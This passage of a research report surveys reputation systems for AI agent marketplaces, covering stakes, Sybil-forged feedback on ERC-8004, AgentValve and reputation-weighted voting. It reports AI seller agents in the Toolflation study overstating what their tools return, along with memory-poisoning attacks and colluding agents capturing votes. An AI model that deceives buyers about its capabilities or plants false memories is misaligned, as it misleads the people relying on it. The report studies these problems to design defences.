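An agent that plans ahead also counts the income it would lose later. Its patience, *β*, is the weight it gives to income one period from now relative to income today. Gatta and colleagues solve the model exactly for the limiting case in which reputations barely change, so a returning cheat's volume stays small. Using their solution and the same figures, the table gives the volume above which betrayal pays for a cheat that comes back with 1% of the largest volume.

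| Patience (*β*) | No stake | Stake of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | never |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | never |
| 0.9 | never | never |

Reputation alone keeps a patient agent honest, but it does little to restrain an owner that is about to close down or expects a better rival to take its customers next month.

In every case in this table where betrayal is profitable, it is profitable for the agents with the best reputations. An agent profits from betrayal when what it can take once, minus the stake it loses, is worth more than its honest income from then on. The pattern reverses if coming back is free. With no stake, no cost of return and a patience of 0.9, agents with a volume below 0.135 do best by cheating and coming back repeatedly, while larger agents stay honest. Gatta and colleagues checked the exact solution by solving the full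 model numerically, and it becomes less accurate as reputations change faster.

The temptation to cheat also depends on how much of an agent's reputation survives a betrayal. Suppose each period's rating counts for 10% of the score, and an agent with a rating of 0.90 steals once. Its rating falls to 0.81 and its record is as long as before. Under the demand formula that Gatta and colleagues use in their simulations, it keeps about 95% of its business, whereas a new identity would start with 1%. Forcing a cheat to start afresh generally made betrayal profitable in fewer of the simulated situations than letting it keep the damaged name. An operator that relies on an averaged score therefore punishes a thief very lightly unless it also takes away the record. It must also make new identities hard to obtain, or the thief will choose whichever option leaves it better off.

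Graduated authority increases an agent's volume as its reputation grows, which can bring it closer to the volume at which betrayal becomes profitable. The marketplace in the example could cap the volume an agent handles at one time at 0.46, however good its record. Escrow helps by lowering *θ*, because an agent can't take a payment that the buyer hasn't released, but it doesn't protect data or accounts that the buyer has already opened to the agent.

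### What a stake costs an honest agent

A high enough stake removes the immediate gain from betrayal, but in the model a very high one also makes honest agents put less effort into their work, because each extra customer brings less profit. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. Effort also falls as an agent's rating rises, because there is less left to gain, but it increases with the length of the agent's record, because a longer record makes a good rating worth more.

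A stake can increase a high-volume agent's temptation to betray when the cost of locking up money is high relative to the rate at which the agent discounts the future, for example with a patience of 0.95 and a locking cost of 7.5%. In the exact solution, though, a higher stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as honest work remains profitable. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fee brings in.

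The model gives every agent the same locking cost, but in practice that cost depends on the owner. At the 42% stake from the example, an agent that handles $1,000 of business must lock up $420 to earn a fee of $100. An owner with spare cash that would otherwise earn 1% over the period gives up $4.20. An owner that has to borrow at 8% over the period pays $33.60, about a third of the fee. An owner that has only $42 and can't borrow is limited to $100 of business, even if its agent has a perfect record.

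Buyers can face the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit a stake before starting work, and that a buyer who disputes the result post a matching bond. A buyer without spare money would then find it harder to complain. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety could become a luxury good if checking an agent's work is expensive, and they call for a minimum level of reliability for all users.

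*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using reputation as collateral, since agents start without assets to borrow against. An agent that defaulted would lose standing instead of money. This would help agents that have long records and little cash. But in the model of Gatta and colleagues, the penalty is only as large as the future business the agent gives up, so it is weak for an impatient agent or one that can rebuild quickly under another name.

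### Whether an agent has an identity to lose

All of these schemes assume that whoever earned a reputation will keep behaving roughly as before and will care about losing it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that neither assumption holds for agents built on language models.

They start from how reputation works among people. An Uber driver whose rating falls below the company's threshold can lose access to the platform. The driver remembers what happened, suffers from the loss and can't easily become somebody else, and other drivers learn from the example. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that such a system needs:

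- an identity that persists
- past behaviour that predicts future behaviour
- repeated dealings with the same party
- memory
- conduct that others can observe
- sensitivity to punishment
- new identities that are costly
- onlookers who learn from what happens to others

Humans meet them, they argue, because each has one body that lasts, suffers and can't be copied.

An agent includes a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its owner can replace any of these and keep the same name. New instructions alone can greatly change how it behaves. In research that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. The model's weights stay fixed while it works, so a bad review doesn't change the model. A note about the review in the agent's external memory might change the agent's behavior, but the owner can delete the note and an attacker can forge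 one. One attack used ordinary queries to plant false memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) traces the instability to the underlying models, which keep no state between calls, answer with some randomness and react to the wording of a prompt. Hu and colleagues cite the paper's tests, in which agents scored 0.0 for identifiability. They compare such agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, whose legal responsibility has long divided courts, but note that these people at least keep one body.

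### Updates, copies and sales

Model updates are the most common reason an agent's record stops describing the agent. A provider replaces the model behind the agent, sometimes without notice, and the agent keeps the score it earned with the old one. An owner can also deliberately switch to a cheaper model once the score is good. ERC-8004 doesn't prevent this, because it ties the agent's identity to a blockchain address and not to the software behind it.

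An attacker may be able to copy a trusted agent by sending it enough queries to build a model that behaves like it, then alter the copy and offer it under another name. The copy doesn't inherit the agent's record, but customers may trust it because it resembles the original. An owner can also discard an agent with a damaged record and start an identical one in seconds, at almost no cost. Friedman and Resnick studied this kind of identity reset.

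A reputation can also be sold. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) describes a supplier that buys the agent its customers use to compare suppliers. The supplier keeps the agent's software and domain name but nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products, without the customers noticing. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the Agent Name Service, so he has an interest in the remedy he recommends. The problem is still real, because an agent's identity on ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can transfer, and the agent's record goes with it.

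In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the highest bidder for an identity may be a thief. Suppose the identity has the largest possible volume and there is no stake. If it earns 0.1 in fees each period, it is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33, to an honest buyer with a patience of 0.7. A buyer who plans to steal 0.6 once and disappear can outbid that. If honest buyers had a patience of 0.9, the identity would be worth 1 to them, and they could outbid the thief.

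### How far the objection reaches

The simplest reply to Hu and colleagues is that an agent's reputation can discipline its owner, who remembers, loses income when the score falls, and chooses the model and the instructions. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the decision-maker who weighs future fees against a theft today is easiest to understand as an owner. Hu and colleagues accept that today's services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They expect this accountability to weaken as chains of agents hiring other agents grow longer, until the person at the top takes the blame for things beyond their control, and as some agents come to run without an owner.

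They also consider the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies. They reply that shareholders, managers and employees suffer when a company's reputation is damaged. An agent's known owner would suffer in the same way, so their argument is strongest for open registries, where an agent's controller can remain anonymous, and much weaker for card networks that verify owners before the first payment.

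A score can also be useful without punishing anyone, because buyers mostly want to know how the next job will go. Hu and colleagues argue that silent updates make those predictions less reliable too. The size of this effect has to be measured, and it will differ between an agent that changes its model once a year and one that changes weekly. A score that gives less weight to older evidence adjusts faster after an update. With the forgetting factor of 0.9 from Jøsang and Ismail's scheme, seven new reviews outweigh all earlier ones, but this does not help against a thief who buys a good reputation and uses it once.

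Hu and colleagues want protection that doesn't depend on an agent's past. They would monitor every agent continuously and have the system restrict or stop any agent that departs from its declared behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues agree for high-stakes work, but would monitor a reputable agent less closely on routine jobs. Gatta and colleagues' model gives some support to both positions, because in it a good reputation makes a patient agent safer but can make an impatient one more dangerous.

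Hu and colleagues also propose tying each record to the exact model, instructions, tools and memory that earned it, so that any change triggers a fresh evaluation and resets the reputation. Some of the technology this requires is being developed. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) took on the TRACE specification, which uses secure hardware to produce evidence of what an agent is running. The Agent Name Service is meant to show when an agent's software or owner has changed.

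However, a full reset after every change would be harsh. An agent improved every week would be a newcomer every week, and its owner might delay a security fix to protect its score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how fine-grained the link should be. Instead of a full reset, an operator could keep the agent's rating but shorten its effective record, which in Gatta and colleagues' terms means leaving *F* unchanged and reducing *M*. The updated agent would then go back to smaller jobs for a while without starting from nothing.

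## Forged reputation and what it does to honest agents

Tying a record to an agent's current software protects nobody if the agent's owner wrote the reviews. An owner can post such reviews through Sybil identities (many identities that one party secretly runs), each posing as a separate customer.

### What an ERC-8004 record contains

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard for agents that belong to different organisations and have no prior reason to trust one another. It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, in which the owner describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from customers. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that puts down a stake and runs the job again.

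A feedback record contains the agent's number, the rater's blockchain address, a rating, and up to two tags that name what the rating measures, such as uptime. It can also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment. Raters can withdraw their feedback, but the record stays visible, and anyone can add a reply to it.

The program that runs the reputation registry rejects feedback from an agent's owner and authorised operators, but it checks nothing else about the rater. In the August 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a task had to authorise the customer to give feedback. That rule would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's rating, although an owner could still have authorised fake customers of its own.

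The standard sets no scale for ratings. Raters use the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue. An average over all of an agent's records can therefore be meaningless, and a rater can move it as far as they like with a single extreme value.

### What the registries held in May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues measured how people use the standard. They collected every identity and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. The validation registry wasn't yet running on any of these blockchains. The other two registries held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

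| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Gini coefficient of agents per wallet | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.708 |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records that cite a payment or task | 1.3% | 0% | 0.7% |
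| Median cost of adding a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with feedback left after removing flagged raters | 1,312 (84%) | 954 (22%) | 3,770 (13%) |

Xiong and colleagues counted the services that owners declared but didn't check whether they worked, so the share of agents with a working service may be even lower. More than half of the Ethereum identities had no registration file at all.

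Wallets don't reliably show who owns the agents. On Base, one account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses, so a large holder may only be a distributor. The low Gini coefficient on BSC could understate concentration, because one party can spread its agents over many wallets, and two templates accounted for 85% of the BSC agents with a usable description. Concentration was even higher in the registry's first hours. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that the first 10,000 agents were registered in less than eight hours and that ten wallets held 51.4% of them. A single address had written 65.8% of those agents' feedback.

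Raters rarely offered evidence that they had used the agent. Because they might have paid for it without including proof, Xiong and colleagues looked for payments by every rater on Base. Only 6.2% had made any payment of the kind agents use there, to anyone, during the period. The other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the feedback, though some of them may have used free services or paid in another currency.

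Forging a long record is also cheap, at about 54 cents for 200 records on Base, so a cautious formula such as the Wilson score offers little protection. For the typical agent with ratings out of 100, one extra top rating was enough to lift the average to 90. But there was little money to steal, since agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70. These figures therefore come from a market with very little trade.

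### How the flagging worked and how it could err

An address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund it before it can post feedback. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater back to the account that first sent it money, and then to whoever had first funded that account. They treated raters with the same original funder as one coordinated group, even if the raters worked on different blockchains.

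This method can flag honest people, because unrelated accounts can share a funder. An exchange may send money to thousands of customers from one account, and a marketplace may give new users a small sum to get started. The study excluded funders that were smart contracts, since these often serve many unrelated users, but a company can also pay its customers from an ordinary account. A monitoring company that tests agents from 20 addresses would also look like a Sybil group, even if its feedback were accurate.

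The method can also miss fakes, for example if an owner funds them from unrelated sources. Excluding smart contracts probably let some through. In a separate check, Xiong and colleagues found 80 raters on Base that one operator had funded through a contract. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the raters never did anything again.

The study gives no error rate, and the BSC result depends heavily on one group of 20 raters with a common funder. They wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all the feedback on BSC, and nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. This looks automated, but 70 is an odd score for an owner to forge for its own agent. Even if the group were honest, the share of BSC agents with independent feedback would still be small, because few other raters were active there.

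### What honest agents lose

Forged reviews reduce the value of genuine ones. Suppose a market has 100 good agents and 100 bad ones. Honest customers have given long, favourable records to 60 of the good agents and 5 of the bad ones, so a buyer who picks an agent with such a record gets a good one 92% of the time. If the owners of 55 more bad agents forge the same kind of record, the figure drops to 50%, which is no better than choosing blindly. The 60 good agents have not changed, but buyers no longer have a reason to prefer them or pay them more.

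Cautious buyers may respond by ignoring feedback from raters who look suspicious. They then treat many agents with genuine customers as newcomers, with the same disadvantages as any agent without a record. If buyers wrongly flag genuine customers as suspicious, an honest agent loses its reviews without having broken any rule.

Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without flagged feedback for agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback. Flagged raters had raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and barely changed it on Base. On Ethereum, flagged raters favoured the agents that buyers were most likely to consider. Of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had flagged feedback, compared with 26% of all rated agents. An honest competitor in that group would look worse because nobody had inflated its score.

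An AI agent's owner can also mislead buyers without fake customers, and the agent may do so without being told to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets with real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. AI sellers wrote the tools' descriptions, and AI buyers chose from these descriptions without seeing reviews. The sellers' only instruction was to get selected more often. Sellers on all five tested models advertised data that their tools mostly failed to return.

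On Amazon, buyers chose the most capable tool about 63% of the time with its original description. That share fell to 49% with sellers running on GPT-5.6 Sol, 47% on Grok 4.6, 21% on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 11% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. It rose to 70% with Claude Opus 5. Buyers mostly switched to other capable tools, except in the Gemini markets, where descriptions became so alike that buyers tended to take the first tool on the list. The buyers' success rate in those markets fell from 89% to about 30%, close to what random choice would give. Sellers exaggerated only mildly when asked, in one added sentence, to claim only what their tools returned. Tang and colleagues also suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool actually returns, so buyers can check the claims.

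### Tying reviews to payments

The most direct way to keep out feedback from fake customers is to require every record to refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. The optional proof in ERC-8004 doesn't help because nobody verifies it. On Base, flagged raters wrote 92.6% of the records with a payment proof, the same share as for records without any evidence.

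To verify a payment, a registry would have to match it to a particular agent, which is often impossible. Several agents can share one wallet, and marketplaces may hold the money in escrow before releasing it. Of the 669 records on Base that cited an identifiable payment, 668 led to the same escrow account. The registry would therefore need the marketplace's records of which agent did each job.

A verified payment still doesn't show that the buyer and seller are different parties. An owner that pays itself gets the money back, minus fees. On a marketplace that takes 5% of a $20 job, each forged review costs $1, so 200 of them cost $200 instead of 54 cents. But honest agents pay the same 5% on every real job, so a fee high enough to deter forgery also makes honest work more expensive. Networks that charge almost nothing offer the least protection.

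Xiong and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to customers who have paid more, or requiring raters to put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their feedback. Changing a score would then cost more as the value at stake grew. But wealthy customers would have more influence, and an agent with many small customers would build its reputation more slowly.

Another recommendation is to replace the average with a median, which a forger can control only by writing about half of an agent's records. This would remove the effect of a single extreme rating. On BSC and Base, where flagged raters wrote over 90% of the feedback, the registry would also need to limit how much one group of raters could contribute. It could set a limit per funder, but the unrelated customers of one exchange might then have to share one limit.

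### The copying argument

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that symmetric formulas, a large class, can't detect fakes from the pattern of ratings alone. Jonathan Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains that a system is symmetric if relabelling its participants leaves their reputations unchanged. Only the pattern of ratings matters, and nobody has a special position. The net count, the Beta score and the Wilson score are symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers.

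Symmetric reputation formulas ignore agents' names, which makes them vulnerable to fakes. Suppose that agent R ranks below agent P. R's owner creates a fake copy of every agent in the network, including P, and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The network now has two halves that differ only in their names, so a symmetric formula must give the fake P the same score as the real P. R's owner now runs an agent that ties with P. The only symmetric formulas that prevent this attack are useless because they give every agent the same score.

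In the earlier EigenTrust example, P, Q and R had scores of 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12. If R's owner copies the network and all six agents start with equal trust, the originals and the copies each hold half of the total. The real P and its copy each score 0.24. The real R scores only 0.06, but its owner also controls the three copies, so the owner's share of all trust rises from 0.12 to 0.56. The guaranteed minimum rank in AgentRank-UC can be exploited in the same way if every identity gets an equal share, because each fake receives a share too.

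A formula can resist forged copies of agents only if it treats some agents differently from others. If all trust starts at one real agent, P, and moves only along ratings, the copies get nothing, because no real agent has rated them. But a group of honest new agents that have dealt only with one another also gets nothing, because no one outside the group has rated them. Other agents can have a reputation only if a chain of ratings leads from P to them, so whoever chose P has power over everyone's score.

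Reputation scores could instead be calculated separately for each buyer, starting from the sellers and other agents that buyer trusts. Cheng and Friedman showed that some formulas based on paths or flows through the trust network resist Sybil identities under certain conditions. In the maximum-flow version, each trust relationship is like a pipe of limited width, and a seller's reputation with a buyer is the most that can flow from the buyer to the seller. Nobody then has power over everyone's scores, but a buyer that trusts nobody yet can't evaluate any seller.

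Breaking the symmetry doesn't always prevent Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that reputation systems can remain open to highly profitable ones, and proposes stricter requirements. One problem is that fake identities can reuse the same trust. Suppose the trust links leading to a dishonest seller have a total limit of $20, and the seller has ten fakes behind it. Each fake can have a reputation of $20, so buyers who entrust $20 to each of them lose $200.

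### AgentValve: a limit on what fakes can take

*AgentValve*, which Zhang, Luo and Kate proposed in October 2026, prevents this by using up trust with every payment. By then, people had registered more than 550,000 agents on blockchain-based markets. The design builds on Bazaar, a 2011 system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces, and aims to limit losses without determining who is honest. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes another protocol with that aim, which limits the damage each malicious user can do, simultaneously for every group of honest users.

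In AgentValve, each trust relationship is a one-way link with a limit in money. Suppose buyer E wants to pay seller C $5 and has no link to it, but E has a link to B, and B has one to C. If both links have at least $5 free, C gets the money at once and the system reserves $5 on each link. E then rates the job:

- Good feedback frees both links and creates a new $5 link from E straight to C.
- Neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, only frees the links.
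- Bad feedback permanently removes $5 from both.

Every payment from an honest buyer to a fake seller has to pass through a link from an honest agent to the fake group. If there are two such links with limits of $10 each, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. The fakes can rate one another as often as they like without raising the limits on those links.

The first links come from a set of agents called TrustRoots, which Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and gets a link worth the same amount from one of them. A $20 fee therefore buys $20 of trust however many identities the owner has, and an owner that resets its identity must pay again to get a new starting link.

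Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount that buyers could lose stayed constant, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simpler rules that turned total positive feedback or total reported sales into a spending limit. Those rules had no defence against fake identities, so the comparison doesn't show much about how AgentValve would do against a better rival. Approving a payment over a direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, which is small for a $100 job but prohibitive for a one-cent query.

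### Honest agents outside the network

To see how the system would work today, Zhang and colleagues built a network from real transfers between owners of registered agents on Ethereum from January to August 2026. They generously counted every transfer as a purchase that satisfied the buyer. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, but only 1.8% of the possible buyer–seller pairs were connected, even indirectly.

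They then tried 100 payments of at most about $12 each between owners that did have a route. In 44 cases, the links were too small to carry the payment by any route. Only 50 succeeded, even when the system could split them over eight routes of up to ten links each. If these pairs are typical, fewer than one in a hundred pairs of owners could do business. Most of the refused sellers may be honest, but the system treats them like fakes because no trusted buyer has a route to them that can carry the payment.

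In an artificial network of 8,192 agents, 99% of payments succeeded with two routes of up to ten links. However, every agent in this network started with six links, so none was isolated. The test shows that the system works well once a market has many connections, but it didn't cover how an outsider would make them. A seller that satisfies a $20 customer gains a $20 link from that customer, but other buyers can use the link only if they have a route to the customer. Even a hundred satisfied customers would not help the seller reach buyers who have no route to any of them.

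Bad feedback also harms honest agents. If E rates C badly in the example, B loses $5 of E's trust although it took no part in the job. A dishonest buyer can use this to damage links between honest agents. The design limits the damage because the buyer must pay honest sellers before it can build routes. With routes of up to six links, it can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for every $1 it has paid them.

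Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the money at risk at any one time, not to total losses. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system frees the links and the same seller can cheat again. A dishonest buyer can also tie up links until the deadline and then reserve them again, which blocks honest customers without any bad feedback.

In the Ethereum network, removing the most central link cut off 11.8% of the pairs that had a route, and removing five cut off 29.8%. An owner that controls such a link matters to many buyers and sellers who have never dealt with it. The TrustRoots matter most to newcomers. They don't have to approve each new seller, but each sets a budget for starting links. When the budgets run out, a new seller can't get a starting link even if it is willing to pay.

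## Reputation as voting weight

AgentValve's designers chose its TrustRoots and gave them their influence. Other systems let agents earn influence through their scores. A high-scoring agent's vote carries more weight when a group of agents rates another agent, picks the best answer to a question or decides what goes into a shared database. The outcome then changes the voters' own scores, so cumulative advantage can increase an agent's power as well as its income.

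Blockchain communities used reputation as voting weight before AI agents did. De Filippi, Shimony and Tenorio-Fornés (2021), in *Reputation*, describe organisations in which a member's reputation sets the weight of their vote and can entitle them to a share of the assets. Members may also use these weighted votes to decide whose reputation to raise or cut. Some communities reward members for voting with the majority and penalise them for voting against it. De Filippi and colleagues worry that this leads to oligarchy, because powerful members find it easier to gain trust and members with low reputation get fewer chances to improve theirs.

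### Three rounds with three raters

Suppose raters U, V and W judge an agent's work in three rounds, and the work is bad every time. Each rater's weight is its Beta score, which starts at 0.5 and counts a vote with the weighted majority as a success and a vote against it as a failure. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes much the same rule for AI agents that maintain a knowledge base together. V and W run on the same model, which tends to miss the flaw in this work.

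| Round | Votes for "good" | Votes for "bad" | Verdict | Weights afterwards: U, V, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V and W (1.00) | U (0.50) | Good (wrong) | 0.33, 0.67, 0.67 |
| 2 | V and W (1.33) | U (0.33) | Good (wrong) | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 |
| 3 | V (0.75) | U and W (1.00) | Bad (correct) | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 |

U was right every time but ends with the lowest weight, while V, which was wrong every time, has 1.5 times U's weight. W has the most because it was on the winning side in all three rounds. If the marketplace had checked each vote against a reliable test of the work, U would have 0.80, V 0.20 and W 0.40, and U could outvote the other two together.

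The rule also gives raters a reason to guess what the others will say. Johnson's protocol makes reviewers submit sealed votes and reveal them together, so nobody can copy a vote within the same round. Sealed votes can't help U, though, because V and W make the same mistake without copying.

Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents that followed fixed rules. Some were honest, some malicious, and others lazy, faulty or inclined to copy the most reputable voter. With 40% honest agents, 82.6% of accepted items were good, compared with 79.1% under an equal vote. With 25% honest agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Removing the reputation weights lowered this share by 3.2 points in the first case and 6.9 in the second, and removing the sealed votes lowered it by more than 8 points in both. Weighting therefore helped more when fewer agents were honest. But the honest agents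 voted according to each item's true quality, so the simulation did not include honest raters that share a blind spot.

Johnson also argues that honest agents will come to outrank malicious ones, but admits that the argument is circular. It assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight and concludes that the system will strengthen their majority. A few malicious agents with a large enough early lead could stay in control.

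*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a takeover. Ten agents solve a geometry problem, and seven find the right answer. The other three have built up high reputations and now agree on a wrong answer. Their answer wins the vote if each of them has more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times the weight of an honest agent.

Zhang and colleagues combined the answers of ten agents on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. When no agent was malicious, an equal vote scored higher than every conventional reputation scheme tested, including EigenTrust and the Beta score, on three of four measures. When three agents were malicious, a reputation scheme was the best of the older methods on all four. Their own system immediately lowers an agent's weight if its current answer looks wrong or suspicious, and it limits the combined influence of agents that share a model. Under attack, it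 reached 62.0% accuracy on mathematics problems, against 54.4% for the best older method, but results on the other datasets were mixed. Limiting the influence of agents that share a model would reduce the combined weight of V and W if the marketplace knows which model each rater uses.

### Fortytwo: agents that rank one another's answers

*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which AI models run by different people answer the same question and then judge one another's answers. Each participant, called a node, compares random pairs of other nodes' answers and writes a short justification for each choice.

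The network turns these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for tournaments. Each answer *i* has a strength π(*i*), and

chance that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* = π(*i*) ÷ (π(*i*) + π(*j*))

An answer with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The network estimates the strengths that best fit all the observed choices, weighting each choice in proportion to the judging node's reputation. Reputation combines running averages of how often a node's comparisons agreed with the final ranking and how often its own answers won. Higher-reputation nodes also get priority for valuable requests and a larger share of the rewards.

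A node that is alone in being right can lose reputation in Fortytwo, just as U does. Fortytwo partly protects against this by requiring new nodes to pass tests with known answers before they join.

A group of 35 nodes running three open models scored 85.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, while a majority vote among the same models scored 68.7%. The group also scored 84.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 99.6% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. It needed about 40 times as much computing as a single model.

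Reputation seems to explain little of the gain over majority voting. Larin and colleagues removed features one at a time and tested the system on GPQA Diamond. Removing the weights on judges lowered the score from 84.9% to 83.2%, or about three questions, while removing the written justifications lowered it by 5.3 points. Reputation probably matters more when some nodes are hostile. Accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of nodes gave random or adversarial rankings, and Larin and colleagues report that weighting made the group more resilient.

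Larin and colleagues also say that poor performers will lose influence and eventually drop out, raising the network's average ability. The rules make this plausible, since a node whose reputation falls below a threshold has it reset to zero and must take the entry tests again. But they report no experiment that followed nodes as they joined, lost reputation and left, so they haven't shown whether the excluded nodes would be weak ones or good ones that often disagree with the rest.

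To limit collusion, the network reduces the weight of nodes that rank each other suspiciously high, but this could also hurt good nodes. In a group of 35, random rankings would put any given node in another's top half about 51% of the time, and the usual limit is 1.2 times that, or 62%. If one node puts another in its top half 80% of the time, the formula cuts the weight to 16% or less. Honest judges would also rank a much better node that highly, so the published formula doesn't distinguish collusion from accurate ranking.

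### Bittensor: voting weight for sale

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people to provide AI services. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting protein structures. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the network pays both in newly created TAO, its own currency. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Miners and validators each receive 41% of a subnet's payments, and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

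In Bittensor, a validator's voting weight equals its stake, the TAO that it and its backers have deposited, regardless of its record as a judge. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded, and reduces any higher score to that level (Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*). Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake. If the largest gives a miner 0.2 and the others give it 0.8, the limit is 0.2 and the others' scores are reduced to 0.2. If the largest gives 0.8 and the others 0.2, no score is reduced and the stake-weighted average is 0.56. The system also penalises validators that score a miner above the limit, so a small validator loses income when it gives a high score to a good miner that the largest one has underrated.

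Lui and Sun analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025.

| Concentration within subnets | Stake | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% of wallets, median subnet | 90% | 24% |
| Share of the top 1% of wallets, lowest and highest subnet | 38% to almost 100% | 12% to 57% |
| Mean Gini coefficient | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Median Gini coefficient | 0.99 | 0.93 |

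The mean Gini coefficient of rewards was 0.98 among validators and 0.53 among miners. Validators' rewards closely followed their stake, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 across subnets. Miners' rewards correlated only weakly with their performance scores, at about 0.10 to 0.30. These scores are the validators' opinions, so they don't independently measure the quality of the work.

Some subnets in the data had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, so the figures seem to include every wallet that ever took part. This probably makes stake look more concentrated than it was on any one day, since many wallets came and went. But even in the daily records, the largest 1% to 2% of wallets (about three to five in a subnet of 256) typically held a majority of stake.

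Lui and Sun recalculated past payments under several reforms. Three of the reforms tied rewards more closely to performance, and the table shows the largest change in each correlation for miners.

| Reform | Performance and reward | Stake and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust each wallet's payment by its performance score | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Replace part or all of a miner's rank with its performance score | +0.36 | −0.91 |
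| Add a bonus of up to 20% for high performance | +0.009 | −0.0035 |

Only the second reform made much difference, and at full strength it almost removed the link between stake and reward. A separate proposal was to cap each wallet's counted stake at that of the 88th-percentile wallet. Under this cap, a coalition would have needed about 20% of the wallets for a majority. This estimate assumes that nobody reacts to the new rule, but a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets.

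The data end the day before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets, so they describe the older network.

### Whether earned weight would spread power

Voting weight that agents earn could be more evenly spread than Bittensor's, partly because a Beta score can't exceed 1, while a wallet can hold any amount of stake. If 99 agents have a score of 0.5 and one has a perfect score, the top 1% of agents have about 2% of the votes. Johnson's simulation gave a Gini coefficient of only 0.11 to 0.12 for reputation. But the coefficient was almost the same when reputation had no effect on votes, so the low figure mostly reflects the narrow scale of the scores.

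Money can still buy earned weight indirectly. Johnson acknowledges that owners with more computing power can enter more reviews, earn more reputation and gain more influence. An owner can also spread its agents over many identities, each below the maximum weight. EigenTrust doesn't keep scores within a narrow range either, so one agent can in principle collect a large part of the total. Earned reputation may therefore spread power among agents without spreading it among owners. Neither Johnson nor Lui and Sun tested the two kinds of weight on the same network.

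Earned weight takes time to build, which protects established voters against newcomers with better judgement. On Bittensor, a newcomer with enough money can gain influence at once. Under either system, an operator that wants wide participation would need to limit each owner's influence, which requires knowing who the owners are.

### An elected allocator and an elected figurehead

Voting weight gives an agent power only if the vote decides something. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested how an elected leader's authority affects the differences between agents. They didn't test reputation scores, but their experiment distinguishes holding a leader's title from controlling work.

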